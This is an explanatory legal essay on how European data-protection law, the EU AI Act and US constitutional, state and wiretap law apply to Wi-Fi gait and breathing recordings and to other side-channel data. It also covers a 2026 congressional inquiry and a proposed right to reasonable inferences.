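Most privacy laws protect information in a form that people can read, such as a letter, a photograph or a medical file. A Wi-Fi recording of a stranger walking past a café is harder to classify, because it is a series of numbers from which a model may or may not be able to identify the stranger. The stranger's legal protection depends on whether the recording is personal data, whether it is biometric data, and whether collecting it is a search. The first two matter most in Europe, and the third is an issue of US constitutional law.

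### Personal data without a name

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identified or identifiable person. The café visitor is identifiable if someone could work out who they are by means reasonably likely to be used. Mondaq's *The art of staying anonymous confirmed European court decides* lists the factors to consider, including cost, time, the technology available at the time and technological developments. The GDPR's preamble also mentions singling a person out, so a café that recognised the same unnamed visitor every week and treated them differently would probably be handling personal data.

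A café can easily identify the visitor if it can match the recording to a card payment made at the same moment. Someone who holds only the recording has a better argument that it is anonymous. In the *MultiGait* study, existing methods did poorly at recognising people weeks or months later, so gait alone may not yet be a likely way to identify a returning visitor. But a recording that can't be used to identify anyone today could become personal data when a better model appears.

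Whether the law applies can also depend on who holds the file. The EU Court of Justice confirmed this in September 2025, in a case that began with the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It passed some to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the Board could link the codes to people. The Court held that the comments remained personal data for the Board but might not be for a recipient with no realistic way to identify the writers. According to A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data*, the EU's data protection supervisor had argued that such coded data is always personal data. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, describes the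 Court's position as a relative approach to data protection law.

datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* points out that data is anonymous for a recipient only if they have neither the list of names nor any other reasonable way to identify people. The second condition matters more for gait than for coded comments, because the pattern that identifies a walker is in the signal itself and remains when the names are deleted from a file of Wi-Fi recordings. A company might recognise the people in such a file, but only if it had labelled recordings of them.

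The European Commission tried to write a version of the relative approach into the GDPR in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under draft wording reproduced in comments from member states (Council of the EU, 2026), information that only third parties can link to a person would be personal data "only for those third parties who have such means at their disposal". The GDPR would then not cover a company's collection of gait recordings if the company could not identify the walkers itself. Austria welcomed a compromise that kept the existing definition of personal data, while Sweden wanted to keep discussing a clearer one. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, quotes the data protection supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as saying that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

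The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 and kept the existing definition. The European Parliament still had to agree its own position before the final negotiations could start, so the proposal has not yet changed the law.

The GDPR also exempts people who handle data for purely personal or household purposes. A customer who uses a router to detect movement in their own living room would normally qualify. But in a 2014 case about a security camera on a family home, the Court of Justice refused the exemption because the camera also covered the street. By the same reasoning, the owner of a router that regularly records the neighbours through a shared wall might have to comply with the GDPR.

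### When a gait becomes biometric data

A recording can be personal data without being biometric data. PANELFIT, an EU-funded project that wrote guidelines for researchers, derives four criteria from the GDPR's definition:

1. The information is personal data.
2. It results from specific technical processing.
3. It relates to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.
4. It allows or confirms that person's unique identification.

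Gait is a behavioural characteristic, so it easily meets the third criterion. The second and fourth depend on what someone does with the recording. A photograph of a face becomes biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that make unique identification possible, for example by measuring the face. Similarly, a stored series of beamforming reports is probably not biometric data yet, but the signature that a recognition network calculates from it probably is.

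Under its strictest rules, the GDPR generally prohibits using biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. A fall detector that analyses gait without trying to recognise anyone would not trigger this prohibition. If its owner later ran a recognition model on the stored recordings, the prohibition would apply from then on. Recordings can therefore accumulate under weaker rules before anyone uses them for identification.

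It is also unclear how accurate a system must be before its data "allow" unique identification. The Karlsruhe network almost always picked the right person, so its data seem to qualify. If a system can only produce a shortlist of five people, a court could reasonably decide that the shortlist identifies nobody, or that it is enough to identify someone when the café also knows which of the five was in town.

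According to White, the Council's position on the Digital Omnibus would allow the use of sensitive data in biometric verification, with safeguards. This might help an employer that uses gait recognition to open a door for staff who agree to it, but it would not obviously help a café that wants to recognise passers-by, because verification checks a claimed identity and passers-by have not claimed one.

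### Sensitive facts that nobody stated

The GDPR gives extra protection to information about health, sexual orientation, religion and several other subjects. A breathing record contains no diagnosis, but a model may be able to infer one. Three rulings by the Court of Justice suggest that the extra protection can cover inferred information.

In 2022, the Court considered a Lithuanian rule that required officials to publish declarations naming their partners. It ruled that the protection applied because a partner's name can indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the protection doesn't depend on whether the revealed information is correct or whether the company wanted it. In 2024, it ruled that a customer's online order for a medicine sold only in pharmacies is health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription and might be for someone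 else.

These rulings probably cover a company that runs the antidepressant network on its customers' sleep recordings. It could not avoid them by arguing that the network is sometimes wrong or that poor sleep has many causes.

It is much less clear whether the recordings are health data before anyone runs such a network. If the possibility of such an inference were enough, almost every recording of a human body would be health data, even one used only to switch off the lights. In the three cases, an ordinary person could deduce the information from a name or a medicine. The Court has not decided whether the same rule applies when only a trained model could do so.

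### Gait in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates some uses of such data directly, and its preamble lists gait, heart rate and keystroke characteristics as features a biometric identification system might use. The Act's definition of biometric data omits the GDPR's requirement of unique identification. But according to recital 14, as reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 14* (2024), the term "should be interpreted in light of" the GDPR's definition. The same recital mentions sorting people into categories and recognising their emotions, which can be done without identifying anyone. It is therefore somewhat unclear whether the Act's rules on biometric data cover a system that infers a stranger's mood from their walk without identifying them.

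Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited several practices that could involve radio signals. Police may not use real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person. The rule isn't limited to cameras, so it could apply to police who compared passers-by with a database of Wi-Fi signatures. The Act also bans most emotion recognition at work and in schools, and systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. It also bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or CCTV, but this ban doesn't cover gait recordings collected from routers.

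A café that identified customers by their walk would not break the ban on police use, but the Act still classes remote biometric identification as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that on 7 May 2026 EU negotiators provisionally agreed on changes to the Act.

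### Heat, beepers and the inside of a home

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't restrict a café owner or a neighbour who isn't acting for the government. Police usually need a warrant to collect information in a way that counts as a search.

The leading case on signals from a home is *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). A federal agent in a parked car pointed a thermal imager at Danny Kyllo's home in Oregon to look for heat from lamps used to grow cannabis. Part of the roof and one wall were warmer than the rest. The Supreme Court ruled that the scan was a search, because the police had used technology to learn something about the inside of a home that they could otherwise have learned only by going in.

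The government argued that the imager measured only heat on the outside walls, and that anything about the inside was an inference. The Court rejected "the novel proposition that inference insulates a search", citing *United States v. Karo*, in which police had used a radio beeper hidden in a can of ether to work out that the can was inside a house. The Court also worried that an imager might reveal when an occupant took a daily bath, much as Hart's meter readings showed a shower at noon.

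*Kyllo* strongly supports treating police use of LeakyBeam as a search, since LeakyBeam infers whether someone is home from signals outside. In a 2014 case with more similar facts, US marshals in Kansas had, before entering a house, used a handheld radar that could detect breathing through a wall. The appeals judge Neil Gorsuch, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote that using such a tool without a warrant raised "grave Fourth Amendment questions". The court didn't resolve them, because it found the officers had enough other reasons to believe the man was home.

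However, *Kyllo* limited its rule, at least on the facts of that case, to technology that is "not in general public use". Millions of homes may soon have routers that detect motion, and a prosecutor could argue that the police used nothing unusual. A good reply would be that models that read a stranger's breathing through a router are still uncommon. That reply will get weaker if such models become a standard feature, so the protection could shrink as surveillance becomes more common.

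### Smart meters in Naperville

Naperville, Illinois, ran its own electricity utility and replaced its customers' meters with smart meters that took a reading every 15 minutes. It kept the readings for up to three years. A residents' group sued, and in 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that collecting the readings was a search. As in *Kyllo*, the technology revealed what was happening inside a home. The residents also had not voluntarily given the data to an outside company, because the city itself collected it.

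But the court ruled that the search was reasonable. The utility collected the readings to run the electricity network and did not intend to prosecute anyone, so the intrusion was smaller than in a police search. The judges warned that their conclusion might change if the city took readings more often or made them easier for police to obtain.

Electricity readings taken every 15 minutes are poorly suited to recognising a kettle, but this doesn't weaken the ruling much, because under *Kyllo* an intrusion into the home can be a search even if it reveals nothing intimate. The quality of the inference matters more when a court decides whether a search was reasonable. The later Sacramento ruling rested on a state law about electricity data, so it didn't depend on this question.

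### From phone records to routers

The café visitor is in a weaker position than someone at home, because anyone in the street can watch them walk. In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled that police did not conduct a search by using a beeper to follow a car on public roads. Later cases have limited that rule. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that police had conducted a search by obtaining seven days of phone location records from a mobile network. The records let police reconstruct the suspect's past movements, in private places as well as public ones, at almost no cost.

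The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended this to records covering only a few hours. *Carpenter* had covered days or months of records, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). In *Chatrie*, police asked Google which phones were within 150 metres of a Virginia credit union around the time of a robbery. Google supplied unnamed records for 19 users, then more detailed records for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search. The Court disagreed, and noted that even a crude beeper could show whether an object "or a person, for that matter" was in a home.

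The government also relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company. The Court refused to apply it. Google had repeatedly prompted people to turn on location recording, sometimes warning that their devices would not "work correctly" without it, and had not told them in the prompt how precise the records would be.

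A café visitor recorded by Wi-Fi has an even stronger answer to the third-party argument, because they never agreed to anything. Their case is weaker in another respect, because one café's records show only that they passed that café. A phone travels with its owner, and the Court placed great weight on the power to search everyone's movements in one database. A company that could recognise people across millions of routers would hold a similar database, and a police request for its records would closely resemble the one in *Chatrie*.

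The government could argue more convincingly than in *Chatrie* that a customer who turns on Comcast's WiFi Motion chose to share the data. But the records describe the inside of a home, where Fourth Amendment protection is strongest. A guest may have less protection than the customer, because the Supreme Court has protected overnight guests but not people who spent a few hours in someone else's flat on business.

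A search can still be legal. The U.S. Supreme Court left a lower court to decide whether the *Chatrie* warrant was valid, and even if it wasn't, the evidence might still be allowed at trial if the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. Since July 2025, Google has stored location histories on users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. That change may protect its users more reliably than the ruling does. An internet provider could similarly keep motion records on the router.

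### Biometric laws in three states

The Fourth Amendment doesn't apply to private companies, so in the US the café's duties depend largely on the state it is in. The table compares four laws.

| Law | Gait | Typing rhythm | Organisations covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (2008) | Not listed | Not listed | Most private organisations |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Listed, if it contains identifying information | Listed, if it contains identifying information | Businesses above certain size or data thresholds |
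| Washington biometric identifiers law (2017) | Not listed, but "unique biological patterns" might include it | Not listed | Those that enrol people in a database for commercial purposes |
| Washington My Health My Data Act (2023) | Listed, if it contains identifying information | Listed, if it contains identifying information | Most businesses, including small ones |

Illinois has the best-known law because people can sue for $1,000 or more without proving financial loss. But its definition covers only eye scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the hand or face. A café in Chicago that recognised customers by their faces without consent could face a costly lawsuit, but the law would probably not apply if it recognised them by their walk, even though they might be even less likely to notice.

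California's definition is much wider and includes sleep, health and exercise data that contain identifying information. The state's law counts inferences as personal information if a business uses them to build a profile of someone. In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that people have a right to see such inferences, including those the business generated itself. But a single café would usually be too small for the law to cover, and people can sue only over certain data breaches.

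The Washington health law fits inference best. It covers health information that a business derives from other data, and it specifically mentions algorithms and machine learning. A business generally needs consent to collect the data unless it needs them for a service the person requested. A Seattle café that stored identifying gait signatures of passers-by would probably need their consent, because they haven't requested a service. People can also sue under the state's consumer protection law.

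The laws that mention keystrokes protect typing rhythms that can identify a person, but they don't classify the typed words as biometric data. A program that recovered an email from the sound of the keys, with no attempt to identify the typist, would fall outside all four biometric definitions.

### Wiretap law and speech without a microphone

The US federal Wiretap Act prohibits using a device to acquire the contents of a private communication without consent or legal authority. The device doesn't have to be a microphone, and the Act covers "aural or other acquisition", so the eavesdropper doesn't have to hear anything. Someone who used a telescope and light sensor to recover a private conversation from a lamp, or turned gyroscope readings directly into text, would have difficulty arguing that the Act did not apply.

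Partial results are harder to classify. "Contents" includes any information about the substance or meaning of a communication. Sixteen digits of a card number would qualify, and so might a transcript with half the words wrong if it revealed the subject of the call. Detecting only that someone was speaking probably would not qualify.

The Act doesn't apply well to typing, because the clicks of a keyboard aren't speech and someone who types a note to themselves isn't communicating with anyone. Even a device that records keystrokes directly can fall outside the Act. In 2004, a federal court in California dismissed a charge against a man accused of fitting a recorder to the cable between a keyboard and a computer, because the signal had not yet entered a system that carried it any further. An eavesdropper who records only the sound doesn't capture even that signal. Other laws, such as those on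 computer fraud or identity theft, might apply when the eavesdropper uses a stolen password.

Beamforming feedback raises a different problem because it is a message that devices broadcast unencrypted. In 2013, a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit against Google, whose street-photography cars had collected data from unencrypted home Wi-Fi networks. The court ruled that such data was not "readily accessible to the general public" under the Act. But the cars had collected emails and passwords, which people meant to send. People don't use beamforming reports to communicate how they walk, so a court could accept that a report is a communication and still decide that a passer-by's gait is not part of its contents.

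### The 2026 letter and memorandum

None of these laws requires manufacturers to build devices that leak less. In a letter dated 4 March 2026, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Shontel Brown asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to examine the problem. They complained that the government had neither warned the public nor required phone and computer makers to add protection.

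The letter asks GAO to assess the scale of the threat, how well the government protects its own information, and what more it could safely tell the public. It also asks what it would cost to add countermeasures to consumer electronics, and whether the government should require them. GAO last reviewed the subject in 1986, when it told the Defense Department to clarify its policies but did not check whether the protection worked.

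A Congressional Research Service memorandum published by Senator Wyden's office concludes that no federal law gives an agency comprehensive authority over emissions from consumer goods that reveal private information, though two agencies have partial powers.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It has used this power against companies that failed to encrypt customers' data, including the doorbell-camera maker Ring, which agreed to encrypt its home security recordings. The memorandum suggests that encryption might incidentally reduce leaks. It would help when a device gives off signals while storing or sending encrypted data, but would do little about signals from a screen or keyboard, because people can't read or type encrypted text.

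The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can set standards that make home electronics less vulnerable to radio interference, and it has used this and related powers to impose security requirements on certain devices. It is normally concerned with whether one device disrupts another. A display cable could emit too little to disturb a neighbour's television but enough to reveal the image it carries.

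The research service also found no uniform policy on such leaks across federal agencies. A 2001 federal standard for encryption equipment mentioned TEMPEST, but the 2019 version dropped it. According to the memorandum, the danger is uncertain because little is known about how well laboratory demonstrations work in real conditions. That uncertainty is a reason for GAO to investigate, but it also makes an expensive requirement for every phone and laptop hard to justify.

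*Brown, Wyden Urge Federal Watchdog to Investigate an Unmonitored Surveillance Technique* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Shontel Brown, quotes Brown as saying that the government "has known about this threat for years and has failed to act". The lawmakers only asked GAO for a probe, although the headline of Jacobs's article said they had launched one. GAO does not appear to have published a response.

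Even if GAO recommended new rules for manufacturers, they might not help the café visitor, because the memorandum is about equipment that reveals the data it processes, not signals that reflect off a person's body.

### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study technology law and ethics at Oxford, argue that European law gives people more control over the data they provide than over what companies conclude from it. Someone can correct a wrong address, for example, but may find it much harder to challenge a prediction that they are a bad credit risk.

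Their proposed right covers "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputations and that are hard to verify but affect important decisions. Before using one, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person affected could then challenge the result.

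An insurer that wanted to infer depression from a customer's sleep sensor would have to justify using breathing data recorded for another purpose and show why depression was relevant to the policy. It would also need evidence, beyond a high score on an easy test, that the method worked for people like that customer. The need for evidence would most benefit people wrongly labelled as depressed.

The main objection is that data protection law already covers too much. In *The law of everything* (2018), the legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova argued that almost any information could become personal data as analysis improved, even the weather in a street where sensors monitor people's behaviour. She warned that nobody could comply with such demanding rules if they applied to all information. Truth on the Market uses the phrase in her title to argue that regulators have stretched the GDPR too far. Side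 channels strengthen this objection because vibrations, meter readings and radio reflections can all carry information about people. If all such information triggered the full set of duties, the owner of an ordinary router might need a legal basis for how the router aims its signal.

This is a good argument against treating every signal as sensitive because of what a model might one day infer from it. It is less persuasive against the Oxford proposal, which would apply when an organisation uses a risky inference to make a decision about someone. The proposal would add no duties when a router simply adjusts its signal, but a landlord who used the router's motion records to decide whether to evict a tenant would have to justify the conclusions drawn from them.

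Rules on inferences also have a weakness that rules on collection avoid, because people can challenge an inference only if they know about it. Someone who records Wi-Fi signals from a parked car is unlikely to disclose what they are doing. By the time an organisation announces a new use for old recordings, the people recorded may have no practical way to get the data deleted. Limiting how long companies can keep detailed signals would reduce that risk without requiring anyone to predict what future models can infer.
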